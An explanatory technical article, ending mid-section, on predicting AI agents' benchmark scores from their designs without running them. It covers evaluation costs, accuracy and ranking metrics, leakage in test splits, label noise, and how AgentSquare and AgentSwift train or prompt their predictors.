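# Predicting an AI agent's benchmark score from its design

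## What is being predicted, and why not simply run the benchmark?

An AI agent is a system that uses one or more large language models, with prompts, tools, memory or planning, to carry out a task over several steps. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are sets of test problems, called items, with a scoring rule. The ordinary way to learn an agent's score is to run it on every item, but this takes time and money. Since about 2024, several groups have therefore built performance predictors, which are models that estimate the score from descriptions of the agent and the task, without running the agent.

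The first input, the design description, is the text, code or graph that specifies the agent. *AgentSwift* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method that searches automatically for good designs, includes several such descriptions. One is for ALFWorld, a benchmark of household chores in a simulated home, where the agent reads about its surroundings and types commands. A task might be to put a clean mug on the desk.

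The design is about a page of Python. Its workflow determines which model calls happen, in what order, and what passes between them. It assembles a prompt from worked examples, retrieved memories and the task, draws five candidate replies from the model, holds a vote among them and revises the winner. A planning component has a model break the task into short subtasks. The memory component looks up the three most similar past tasks, has a model grade each for relevance to the present situation, and returns only the most relevant. This design has no tool-use component, but the design that the same method found for M3ToolEval, a benchmark of tasks that need several tools, does. That component is a prompt that lists the available tools and permits one call at a time.

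Such parts work in a loop. In *AgentSquare* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier search method, the agent first splits the task into subtasks, then reasons through them in turn, using memory and tools as needed. It converts each result into an action and revises the plan when feedback shows something went wrong. The loop ends when the agent completes the task or reaches a maximum number of trials.

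The ALFWorld design scored 0.806 with the model GPT-4o-mini. A plain chain-of-thought agent, which only prompts the model to reason step by step, scored 0.512. Li and colleagues also ran the ALFWorld design with the larger GPT-4o, and it scored 0.851, so a description that leaves out the model is incomplete.

### The formal problem

Li and colleagues write an agent as A = (W, M, T, P), for workflow, memory, tool use and planning. The workflow is a graph, W = (N, E). Each node in N is one step that calls a language model, with its own model, prompt, temperature (how random the output is) and output format. The edges E set the order of the steps and carry data between them. For a task description d, Eval_d(A) is the agent's score when it is run on the task. A search over designs looks for the A that maximizes Eval_d(A). A predictor f takes A and d and returns an estimate of that score, f(A,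 d). It is trained to bring its estimate close to Eval_d(A) for agents whose scores are already known. In AgentSwift, f is a fine-tuned language model.

Eval_d(A) can vary between runs of the same agent because language models sample their output. The sensible target is therefore the expected score, and the measured scores a predictor learns from (its labels) are noisy estimates of it.

A predictor can estimate either an agent's expected score on a whole benchmark or its probability of solving each item. Suppose the agent solves item j with probability x_j. If the benchmark score is the fraction of its m items that the agent solves, the expected score is the average, (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_m) / m. Averaging item-level estimates therefore gives a benchmark score, in which overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. The average is not enough to recover the item probabilities, because an average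 of 0.5 fits both an agent that always solves the easier half of the items and never the harder half, and an agent that solves every item half the time.

Item-level prediction is useful when the design can change from one item to the next. *Dynamic Harness Search* (2026) describes a method that uses prediction to assemble a group of agents for each query. On the OfficeQA benchmark, the method chose a single agent for some queries and groups of three or four for others. A design's average benchmark score could not have guided these choices, because it is the same for every query.

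### What a measured score costs

Running a benchmark once costs roughly the number of items, times the model calls per item, times the tokens per call, times the price per token (tokens are the word fragments that providers charge for). A conventional question-answering test usually needs one call per item. For agents, *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports dozens of steps on a single task, each with at least one model call. These calls are also long, because the prompt has to include the task, the tool documentation and the history of the run so far.

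*Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that assist with everyday life, requires about 1,000 runs of some 20 turns each per agent, or 20,000 turns in all. These runs use an estimated 100 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens, or 5,000 in and 2,500 out per turn. The published cost estimates range from $50 to $500 per agent, but the upper figure looks low, because at the listed prices the same token counts would cost about $1,050 for the most expensive agent.

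Smaller costs motivated the early predictors. Shang and colleagues reported that testing a simple chain-of-thought agent on ALFWorld with GPT-4o cost around $60, and Li and colleagues also cite tens of dollars for one agent on one benchmark. That is affordable for a single test, but the AgentSquare design space, which combines modules from 16 published agents, already contains 1,050 combinations before the search generates any new modules. Testing them all at $60 each would cost $63,000 on one benchmark, and many of the designs make more model calls than the simple agent that cost $60 to test.

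More recent figures are mostly higher. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks under common conditions, which took 21,730 agent runs and cost about $40,000, a little under $2 per run. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, analyzed the leaderboard's costs and found that running one agent on all the selected benchmarks cost a median of roughly $800. Shi and colleagues collected costs in June 2026 for three frontier models, all run in the OpenHands agent framework. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on websites, provides figures for several agents and models for November 2026.

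| Benchmark | Items | Cost of one pass | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair), short version | 50 | median $163, highest $1,600 | Ndzomga |
| GAIA (general assistance), various agents | 165 | median $140, highest $2,829 | Ndzomga |
| GAIA, OpenHands agent | 165 | $122 to $1,305 | Shi and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified, full version | 500 | $715 to $935 | Shi and colleagues |
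| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | $641 to $2,270 | Shi and colleagues |
| WebArena-Pro | 300 | $166 to about $800 | *WebArena-Pro* |

The cost of running the same benchmark also varies widely by model. Running the same 165 GAIA items through the same OpenHands agent cost $122 with GPT-5.5 and $1,305 with Claude 5. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer on behalf of different kinds of user, the cost per attempt ranged from $0.26 to $3.26 depending on the model, and it followed the price per token more closely than the number of steps.

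All of these figures are best read as orders of magnitude. The PersonaCUABench figures use list prices, although 68% of the agents' input tokens came from a cache and providers bill cached input at a discount. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) recomputed leaderboard costs from the token logs. One run with a published cost of $489.29 came to $41.76 by their accounting, a factor of 11.7 difference, because cached prompts were treated differently.

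A single run of the benchmark is often too little to tell two agents apart. On 48 shared items of SWE-bench Verified, Srinivasan and Menzies compared the top run, which cost $170.78, with one that cost $34.16. The cheaper run solved seven fewer items, a gap of 14.6 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even in the most favourable case, where the better agent solves everything the other solves and a few items more, the gap must be at least six items in 48, or 12.5 points, to pass the usual 5% threshold, before any correction for the number of comparisons. If the two agents were equally good, a five-to-nil split in either direction would occur by chance one time in 16, and a six-to-nil split one time in 32. A three-point gain from a prompt change therefore cannot be detected without more items or repeated runs, both of which cost more, and most of the leaderboard's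 configurations had only one run.

Developing an agent costs even more, because a team tests it after each change to the prompt, the surrounding code or the model. Shi and colleagues mention dozens of benchmark runs in one development cycle. Thirty runs of the full SWE-bench Verified, at the lowest of their three prices, would cost about $21,000. The runs also take time. Kapoor and colleagues needed hundreds of virtual machines working in parallel to cut their evaluations from weeks to hours.

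Somebody who has two finished agents and wants to know which is better should still run both on the benchmark. A predictor's training labels also come from real runs, so it can save money only when it scores many more designs than were needed to train it, most obviously in automated search. Even then, it lowers only what Srinivasan and Menzies call the evaluation budget, the money spent comparing candidates. The deployment budget, the money spent on the chosen agent's later work, depends on which agent wins.

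### Two uses of a prediction

A predicted score can be used to discard weak candidates during a search or to replace a measured score in a report. The same error may be harmless in the first use and serious in the second. Suppose three agents have true scores of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and a predictor returns 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. A search that keeps the top candidate would still choose the best agent, because the predictions rank the three correctly. But the predictions are too inaccurate to report as scores, because each is 0.30 too low.

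Ndzomga found this split in a related problem, estimating an agent's full score from its results on a subset of the items. When the test agents used a framework absent from the training data, the estimated rankings held up well but the estimated scores became less accurate. Ndzomga argues that the ranking is enough for most practical purposes, such as choosing a model or a framework. That is fair for choosing, but it does not help a buyer who needs to know whether an agent succeeds on 60% or 90% of cases.

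The uses also differ in what happens after a mistake. In AgentSwift, a language model proposes a batch of variants of an existing design, the predictor scores them, and the best one goes on to the next kind of modification. After three such rounds, the search runs the surviving design on the actual benchmark. If the predictor overrated that design, the run reveals the error and only one evaluation is wasted. A good design that the predictor underrated is discarded without being run, so that error goes undetected. The search can still succeed after a fair number of such losses, as long as other good designs remain. When a prediction replaces the measurement, no run follows, so errors in either direction go uncorrected.

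### Earlier work on predicting scores

Predicting a system's performance from its design is an older idea than language-model agents. Neural architecture search, the automated search for good neural-network structures, faced the same difficulty because its early methods had to evaluate a great many candidate networks, which was expensive. Li and colleagues trace the change from such methods, including Barret Zoph and Quoc Le's 2016 search, to later ones in which a learned performance predictor guides the choice of candidates. Li and colleagues borrowed this approach for agents, reasoning that both problems combine a very large design space with expensive evaluation.

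In *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2020), Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues estimated a system's score without training or testing it. They used features of the experiment: the size of the training data, the overlap between vocabularies, the distance between the languages, and in some cases which model it was. As the predictor, they trained gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, on past results from nine tasks. For comparison, ten machine-translation researchers, each with at least three papers in the field, estimated scores on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference. The researchers' typical error was 9.38 points, and 7.29 once they could see the results of other experiments. The predictor's was 6.04, against 12.64 for always guessing the mean.

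The predictor was less accurate when it had to extrapolate. Xia and colleagues varied the amount of training data for two language pairs that the predictor had not learned from. The error was 1.83 points for Turkish to English and 9.97 for Portuguese to English. The Portuguese systems reached high scores, and only two other experiments in the records had scored so well.

*How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) uses 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a collection of language-model tests contributed by many researchers. It predicts each score from the model family, the model's size, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. With results held out at random, a small neural network reached an R² above 0.95, where R² is the share of the variation in true scores that the predictions explain. Random holdout makes this a lenient test, because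 the training data may already include a model's scores on a task with one and with three worked examples, leaving only the score with two to fill in. When Ye and colleagues instead held out all results for certain pairings of model family and task, R² fell to 0.86. Even then, each family and each task still appeared in the training data in other pairings.

The results were uneven outside the range of the training data. R² stayed at 0.93 when the predictor extrapolated from at most two worked examples to three. It was 0.70 for a held-out GPT-3 model with 200 billion parameters and 0.15 for the 535-billion-parameter PaLM, which is too low to be of much use. The study has another limit that matters for agents. Its predictor gave each task its own yes-or-no input, so it could not accept a task that was missing from the records. A predictor of the form f(A, d) takes a written description instead,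 so it will return a number for any task that someone can describe, including one unlike anything in its training data.

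## How is a predictor's accuracy measured, and what counts as an unseen task?

To test a predictor, researchers hold back some of their measured results, train the predictor on the rest, and compare its estimates with the held-back results. The accuracy they find depends heavily on how they make the comparison and which results they hold back.

### Errors and rankings

Suppose a predictor has scored five agents, and a researcher then runs all five on the benchmark. The numbers here are invented.

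| Agent | True score | Predicted score | Error | True rank | Predicted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 5 | 5 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign. Here it is (0.25 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.10) / 5 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors, which here is (0.0625 + 0.0100 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 + 0.0100) / 5 = 0.0255. Squaring gives more weight to large errors, so Agent A contributes a third of the total absolute error but about half of the total squared error.

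R² compares the predictor's squared errors with those from always guessing the mean true score. The five true scores have a mean of 0.60, and their squared distances from it add up to 0.10. The predictor's squared errors add up to 0.1275, so R² = 1 − 0.1275 / 0.10 = −0.275. The negative value means that guessing 0.60 every time would have been more accurate.

The Spearman correlation uses only the ranks. If d is the difference between an agent's predicted and actual ranks, and there are n agents without ties, the correlation equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). The predictor swapped A and B, so Σd² = 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. By this measure the predictor is very good, while the constant guess gives no ranking.

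The two assessments differ because the predictions are too low by 0.15 on average. Adding 0.15 to each prediction lowers the MAE to 0.04 and raises R² to 0.85, while the Spearman correlation stays at 0.90. Only someone reporting the prediction in place of a score needs this correction, and finding its size requires running a few agents on the benchmark. In a real case of this kind, Li and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini a few scored designs, asked it to score others, and got a Spearman correlation of 0.54 but an R² of 0.01.

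Ranking measures therefore suit a predictor that selects candidates, and error measures suit one that stands in for a score. But the Spearman correlation treats every swap of neighbours alike, whereas a search depends mostly on the top of the ranking being right. Swapping A and B gives a correlation of 0.90 and means choosing an agent that is 0.10 worse than the best. Swapping D and E gives the same correlation but doesn't change which agent is chosen. For selection, it is therefore useful to report the gap in true score between the chosen design and the best one available.

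R² has a different weakness because it depends on how widely the test agents' scores are spread. If the five true scores were 1.00, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20, and the predictor made the same errors, R² would be 0.68 instead of −0.275. R² values from different test sets are therefore hard to compare without also knowing the MAE.

Pooling can inflate both R² and the rank correlation. If a test set mixes an easy benchmark with a hard one, a predictor can get a high correlation just by recognizing the benchmark, even if it cannot rank the agents within either. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), which estimates the pass rate of a changing agent from part of its test suite, avoids this by calculating correlations separately within each family of agents. It also reports the MAE in percentage points and a second rank measure, Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, tau is the share of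 pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The five invented agents form ten pairs, nine of them in the right order, so tau is 0.80.

### Successes and failures

When a predictor works item by item, each label is usually a success or a failure. Classification accuracy is the share of agent-item pairs predicted correctly. *GNNs as Predictors of Agentic Workflow Performances* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) introduces FLORA-Bench, a collection of about 600,000 workflow-item pairs for training and testing predictors, and uses classification accuracy as the main measure.

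Accuracy should be reported with the share of successes, because if the agents succeed on 80% of the pairs, a rule that always predicts success is 80% accurate. The overview of FLORA-Bench lists the numbers of workflows, items and pairs, but not this share. Zhang and colleagues removed items that nearly every workflow solved or nearly every workflow failed, keeping only 31 of 161 problems from HumanEval, a programming test. This makes constant guessing less accurate, but it also means that accuracy on the remaining items does not carry over to the full benchmark, where many outcomes are easier to guess.

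AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Suppose two successes have predictions of 0.9 and 0.6, and two failures have 0.7 and 0.2. The success has the higher prediction in three of the four possible pairs, so AUC is 0.75. Accuracy is also 75% if every prediction above 0.5 counts as a predicted success. Halving all the probabilities would leave AUC the same but lower accuracy to 50%, because every prediction would fall below the threshold. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether coding agents will solve particular tasks, uses AUC because it needs no threshold and is robust to an uneven share of successes.

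A predictor can have a high AUC and still not help in choosing an agent. Ge and colleagues tested a baseline that gives each item its average success rate among the agents in the training data. It cannot distinguish between new agents because it assigns them all the same probabilities. Its AUC on SWE-bench Verified was still 0.852, because its predictions reflected which items were easy. Testing whether a predictor can guide design requires comparing agents on the same items.

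### Utility and its chance level

Zhang and colleagues also measure utility, which is closer to what matters in a search. They average each workflow's true and predicted outcomes separately over the test items, then rank the workflows by each average. Utility is the share of the predicted top k workflows that are also in the true top k. For the five invented agents, utility is 0 at k = 1, because the predictor ranks B first when A is actually best, and 1 at k = 2, because A and B are the top two in both rankings.

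A random ranking of n workflows has an expected utility of k/n. That is under 0.03 for the top 5 of 189 workflows and 0.50 for the top 15 of 30, so a utility of 0.6 would be far above chance in the first case but only slightly above it in the second. The formula given by Zhang and colleagues does not specify k. *GLOW* (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which presents a later predictor tested on FLORA-Bench, averages the overlap over every k from 1 to n. This average includes k = n, where the overlap is always complete. By this version the five agents get 0.80, and a random ranking gets (n + 1) / 2n on average, which is 0.60 for five workflows and close to 0.50 for a large number. The lowest utility that Guan and colleagues report for their own predictor is 0.635, on one set of mathematics problems, which is modestly above the chance level of about 0.50.

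Utility at a small k can also penalize mistakes that do not matter. *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (2026) examined the five best workflows from a complete run of AFlow, which searches for workflows by running each candidate, and found that their performance hardly differed on any of the benchmarks. A predictor that picks the sixth-best workflow instead of the fifth-best loses a fifth of its utility at k = 5, even though the two may perform almost equally well.

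### What the predictor has already seen

The choice of which results to hold back for testing matters at least as much as the choice of measure. The easiest method is to pick agent-item pairs at random. In the invented grid below, 1 is a success, 0 is a failure, and the question marks are the four pairs held back.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | ? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
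| Agent B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ? |
| Agent C | ? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent D | 1 | 0 | ? | 0 | 0 |

Every agent and every item still appears in the training data, so a predictor can fill in the missing results without using the agents' designs. It can average the visible success rates of the agent and the item, and predict a success whenever the average is above one half. For agent A on item 2, the rates are 3/4 and 2/3, which average 0.71, so it predicts a success. For agent D on item 3, they are 1/4 and 2/3, which average 0.46, so it predicts a failure. It also predicts a success for agent C on item 1 and a failure for agent B on item 5. If those are the true outcomes, the predictor gets all four right, although it has learned nothing that would apply to a new agent or a new item.

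Splitting workflow-item pairs at random causes leakage, meaning that the training data contain part of the answer. FLORA-Bench uses such a split, with 80% of the pairs for training. Its largest subset pairs each of 189 workflows with each of 2,400 items, so each test item also appears in training with about 150 other workflows.

Stricter tests hold back whole rows, whole columns or more. They form a ladder, roughly from easiest to hardest.

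| Held back | Still in the training data | Status of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent-item pairs | Every agent and every item, in other pairings | Familiar |
| All results for some agents | Every item, with other agents | Familiar |
| All results on some items | Other items from the same benchmark | Unseen item, familiar benchmark |
| A whole benchmark or domain | Other benchmarks, often with the same agents | Unseen benchmark or domain |
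| All designs from one generating system | Another system's designs, often on the same items | Depends on the items |

The word "unseen" is too vague without a noun after it. A new problem from a benchmark that supplied thousands of training labels is an unseen item, but the predictor has already learned from those labels roughly how hard such problems are. For an unseen benchmark, it must also estimate how hard the problems are in general. Li and colleagues describe M3ToolEval as unseen, yet they first fine-tuned their predictor on 30 labelled examples from it. This usefully tests how well a predictor adapts with few labels, but by the definitions in the table the benchmark was no longer unseen.

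Tests on unseen agents also vary in how unfamiliar the agents are. Ge and colleagues test only on agents whose language model and scaffold (the prompts and tools around the model) both appear in the training data, but not together. Their method cannot make predictions for a model it has no results for. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) uses a harder test that leaves out all the runs of one model at a time.

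In the test in the bottom row of the table, the designs are new but the tasks may stay the same. Zhang and colleagues trained predictors on workflows from AFlow, tested them on workflows from another system, G-Designer, and then did the reverse. Trirat, Jeong and Hwang (2025) ran the same kind of test on their own predictor in *Multi-View Encoders for Performance Prediction in LLM-Based Agentic Workflows*. AFlow produces workflows with varying numbers of agents, while G-Designer uses preset types and numbers, so a predictor may learn patterns from one system's workflows that do not hold for the other's. The test matters because a new search method will generate its own kind of design. A change of system may be harder or easier for a predictor than a new domain, depending on how different the systems are.

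Ge and colleagues applied several of these tests to the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. AUC was 0.94 for new pairings, 0.93 for new agents and 0.84 for new items. For new agents, the item averages described above already reach 0.85. The corresponding baseline for new items, which uses each agent's own average success rate, reaches only 0.72. An AUC of 0.84 is therefore well above the simplest baseline for new items, but would be slightly below the one for new agents.

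Harder tests can also give less stable results. In the BIG-bench study, Ye and colleagues found that accuracy varied more from one split to the next as they removed more related results from the training data. Accuracy on a single difficult split may therefore be high or low by chance.

### How much a small test can show

Li and colleagues kept 22 of their 220 labelled designs for testing, and their best Spearman correlation was 0.90. Fisher's approximation is a standard way to estimate the uncertainty. It converts the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which is 1.47 here, and treats z as having a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), or 0.23 for 22 cases. The 95% interval for z runs from 1.02 to 1.92, which corresponds to a correlation between about 0.77 and 0.96. With 200 test cases, the same correlation would have an interval of 0.87 to 0.92.

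The plus-or-minus figures in many results tables measure variation between training runs, not sampling error in the test set. Trirat and colleagues report an accuracy of 79.56% ± 0.25 on mathematics workflows from AFlow, where the 0.25 is the variation over three training runs on the same dataset. That subset of FLORA-Bench has 4,059 pairs, of which about 406 are in the test set. Even if those pairs were all independent, sampling error alone would give a 95% interval of about four points either way. They come from only 42 workflows, so they are not independent and the true uncertainty is larger. The predictor beat the best alternative by 3.12 points. Testing both on the same pairs cancels some of the sampling error, so the lead may well be real, but the ± 0.25 is not enough to show that it is.

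Ge and colleagues report both kinds of interval for their predictor's lead over the baseline in AUC on GSO, a benchmark of code-optimization tasks. When they tested on new items, they resampled the results of 20 random splits and got an interval of 0.054 to 0.067. When they held out GSO entirely, they resampled the tasks and got an interval of 0.040 to 0.166, about ten times as wide. The tests differ in other ways, but much of the difference in width comes from what they resampled, because repeatedly splitting the same tasks cannot show how the result would change with different tasks.

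For a claim about a predictor's accuracy on new benchmarks, the relevant sample size is the number of held-out benchmarks. Testing on thousands of items from one held-out benchmark measures accuracy on that benchmark precisely, but provides only one sample for the broader claim.

Utility has a similar but less visible problem when each workflow has few test items. FLORA-Bench has 30,683 pairs for coding workflows from G-Designer, of which about 3,068 are for testing. These cover 739 workflows, so each has about four test items. With four items, a workflow's "true" success rate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so hundreds of workflows tie and the true top k depends partly on chance.

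### The ceiling set by noisy labels

Labels vary between runs of the same agent, so even a perfect predictor would not match them exactly. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

Scores on single items vary much more between repeated runs than scores on whole benchmarks. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one configuration five times. The overall index had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which has agents operate business software, describes three runs of one agent on one task that scored between 0.000 and 0.679, even though the software started in the same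 state each time.

The item probabilities x_j explain the difference. If attempts are independent, the variance of a benchmark score between runs is Σx_j(1 − x_j) / m² for m items. An item that the agent always or never solves adds nothing to this sum, and one that it solves half the time adds the most. If every item has x_j = 0.5, the standard deviation is 7 percentage points with 50 items and 2.2 with 500.

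Noise between runs limits the R² a predictor can reach. Let V be the variance of the agents' expected scores and N the variance between runs of the same agent. A predictor that gave every agent's exact expected score would have an R² of about V / (V + N) when tested against scores from single runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting a closely related quantity, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between questions rather than from repeated runs of the same question.

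Suppose the standard deviation between runs of the same agent is 1.5 points. If the agents' expected scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest R² a predictor can be expected to reach is 25 / 27.25, or 0.92. If their standard deviation is only 2 points, the maximum falls to 4 / 6.25, or 0.64. Good candidates late in a search tend to have similar expected scores, so the maximum is lowest when the predictor has to choose among them. Averaging four runs for each label would raise it from 0.64 to 0.88, but would require four times as many runs.

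The ceiling is lower still for single successes and failures. Suppose half of all agent-item pairs have a success probability of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. A predictor that knows every pair's probability has an accuracy of 80%, an AUC of 0.80 and an R² of only 0.36. This helps explain why, in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, predictions for the individual runs of a left-out model had an R² that looks poor (0.152) but an AUC that looks fair (0.734).

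Researchers can reduce the noise by repeating runs. Zhang and colleagues ran each workflow three times at temperature 0 to make their labels more stable. Researchers can also estimate the ceiling on a predictor's accuracy. Ge and colleagues use a model that gives each agent an ability and each item a difficulty, and they fit one version of it to all the results, including those held back for testing. This version still reached an AUC of only about 0.945 on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of noise and partly because one ability and one difficulty cannot describe every pairing of agent and item. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that agents attempted several times, its AUC fell by about 0.02 when Ge and colleagues scored it on individual attempts instead of the majority outcome. The AUC of their actual predictors for new items was already well below this ceiling and hardly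 changed, so noise in the labels probably did not limit them much.

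## How does a language model learn to score agent designs?

In AgentSquare, Shang and colleagues predict a new agent's score without training a predictor. They give a general-purpose language model the scores of earlier agents and ask it to estimate the new one's. AgentSwift, which appeared a year later, uses a smaller language model trained on measured scores. The two methods work with similar design spaces, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the training helps.

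### Prompting a model with earlier results

AgentSquare builds each agent from four modules, for planning, reasoning, tool use and memory. It keeps a record, called the experience pool, of the agents it has run and the scores they obtained. At the start, the pool contains published agents that already work well. To score a new combination of modules, AgentSquare sends a language model a prompt with a description of the task, profiles of the modules, and examples from the experience pool. Shang and colleagues write this as

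v′ = π_p(A′, d, P, R, T, M, E)

Here v′ is the predicted score, π_p the language model, A′ the new agent and d the task description. P, R, T and M are the collections of planning, reasoning, tool-use and memory modules, and E is the experience pool. The model's weights stay the same. This approach is called in-context prediction because everything specific to the benchmark comes from the prompt.

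For example, with GPT-4o on the ALFWorld benchmark, Self-Refine, a published agent that criticizes and rewrites its own answers, scored 0.567. Generative Agents, which has a more elaborate memory, scored 0.477, and plain chain-of-thought prompting scored 0.405. If the search proposes combining Self-Refine's reasoning module with Generative Agents' memory module, the prompt contains some evidence about both parts, and the model has to estimate how well they will work together.

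The search also has a language model write new modules as code. Shang and colleagues run agents with these modules on the real benchmark, because the experience pool has no results for new modules. Once a module has a measured score, it joins the pool, and the predictor can score later combinations that include it. On all six benchmarks, the best agent that AgentSquare found contained at least one newly written module.

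To check the predictor, Shang and colleagues combined existing modules at random, ran the resulting agents, and plotted their actual scores against the predicted ones. They did this for six benchmarks and two models and describe the match as close, but they give no correlation or average error. Random combinations are also a fairly easy test, because some of them are poor agents, and a predictor can tell poor agents from good ones more easily than it can separate the similar candidates found late in a search. They also plotted scores for agents from actual searches, again without a summary statistic.

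One prediction cost about 0.025% as much as a full evaluation on ALFWorld with GPT-4o, or 1.5 cents if the evaluation costs $60. Li and colleagues say they abandoned in-context prediction because a search has to call the large model repeatedly, which is expensive. But at that price a thousand predictions would cost $15, a quarter of the cost of one full evaluation, so the saving from a smaller model is modest. Accuracy is a better reason to train a model, since in their tests GPT-4o with scored examples in its prompt reached a Spearman correlation of 0.77 and the trained model reached 0.90.

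### What goes into the training data

AgentSquare plugs its modules into a fixed loop, whereas AgentSwift also lets the workflow vary. In AgentSwift, a planning component is just a prompt and a temperature. A memory component also has a place to store past experience, such as a database that retrieves texts by similarity, and a tool-use component also has a set of tools.

A prompt can be any text, so the number of possible agents is unlimited. To collect training data, Li and colleagues limit themselves to a finite set of agents, which they build by combining ready-made workflows and components from four pools. Each training example is a triple (A_i, d_i, v_i), where A_i is an agent design, d_i is a task description, and v_i is the score the agent obtained when run. Because the task description is part of the input, one model can learn from several benchmarks at once.

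Taking scores from published papers would be cheaper than running agents to get the labels, but scores from different papers are hard to combine. On ALFWorld, chain-of-thought prompting scored 0.405 with GPT-4o in tests by Shang and colleagues, and 0.512 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini in tests by Li and colleagues. On ScienceWorld, a benchmark of simulated science experiments, GPT-4o scored higher, with 0.697 against 0.398 for GPT-4o-mini. Differences in set-up between research groups can evidently affect scores as much as the differences in design that a predictor is supposed to learn.

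When only a few designs can be labeled, it matters which ones are run. Li and colleagues choose them in two stages. They first spread the labels over the combinations of components, then look for designs with especially high or low scores.

### Covering every pair of components

A component may work well with one component and badly with another. For example, a workflow that takes a vote among several answers may gain little from a planning component that makes all the answers alike. The first stage therefore uses a covering array, a list of designs in which every pair of component choices appears at least once.

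Covering arrays are an established way to test many combinations of software settings with few tests. The general definition from NIST, the US standards agency, uses a table with k columns, one for each component, and v possible entries per column. The table has t-way coverage if, for any t columns, all v^t combinations of entries appear somewhere in the rows. AgentSwift uses t = 2.

Suppose each of the four components has three options. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible agents, but nine are enough to cover every pair of options from different components.

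| Design | Workflow | Memory | Tool use | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | single answer | none | none | none |
| 2 | single answer | recent events | full list | one plan |
| 3 | single answer | similar tasks | tool search | revised plan |
| 4 | vote | none | full list | revised plan |
| 5 | vote | recent events | tool search | none |
| 6 | vote | similar tasks | none | one plan |
| 7 | revise | none | tool search | one plan |
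| 8 | revise | recent events | none | revised plan |
| 9 | revise | similar tasks | full list | none |

There are six ways to choose two of the four columns, and each choice has nine pairs of options, which makes 54 pairs. Each of the nine designs contains six pairs, and every pair appears exactly once. For instance, "vote" and "one plan" appear together only in design 6. No shorter list would cover every pair, because the workflow and memory columns alone have nine pairs, and each design contains only one of them.

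In general, the array needs at least as many rows as the product of the sizes of the two largest pools. With ten options for each of four components, the array would need at least 100 rows to cover 10,000 possible agents. For the 1,050 combinations in AgentSquare's starting design space, the minimum is above 32, which is roughly the square root of 1,050.

A model may not be able to learn how well a pair of options works, even if the data includes every pair. For example, only Design 6 has both "vote" and "one plan". If it scores badly, the cause could be that pair, the memory component, the lack of tools, or some other pairing. An average score plus a separate effect for each option requires nine numbers (one for the average and two for each of the four components). Nine scores are just enough to determine these, leaving none to estimate interactions between options.

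The nine designs also omit most combinations of three components, containing only 36 of the 108 in the example. A predictor trained on the array would have no direct evidence about the other 72, so it could easily overlook an agent that works only because of one of them. The covering array is a reasonable way to start with few labels, but a model needs more data, or useful knowledge from its earlier training, to learn much about how components interact.

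### Looking for high and low scores

The second stage adds labels in rounds, using the scores collected so far to decide which designs to run next. For this, Li and colleagues fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each untested design an estimated score, μ(A), and a standard deviation, σ(A), which measures the estimate's uncertainty. A Gaussian process assumes that similar designs have similar scores. AgentSwift's kernel, the rule that defines similarity, is based on the Hamming distance, which here is the number of components in which two designs differ.

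A simple case shows how this works. Before any runs, suppose every design has an estimated score of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. One design is then run and scores 0.70. Let the correlation between two designs be c = 0.5^h, where h is the Hamming distance, and ignore noise in the measurement. The estimate for another design becomes

μ = 0.50 + c × (0.70 − 0.50)

σ = 0.10 × √(1 − c²)

If the other design differs in one component, c is 0.5, so its estimate rises to 0.60 and its standard deviation falls to 0.087. If it differs in all four, c is 0.0625, so its estimate rises only to 0.51 and its standard deviation stays close to 0.10. With many measured designs, the Gaussian process combines the evidence from all of them.

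Two formulas, known as acquisition functions, then determine which designs to run:

a_UCB(A) = μ(A) + κσ(A)

a_LCB(A) = −μ(A) + κσ(A)

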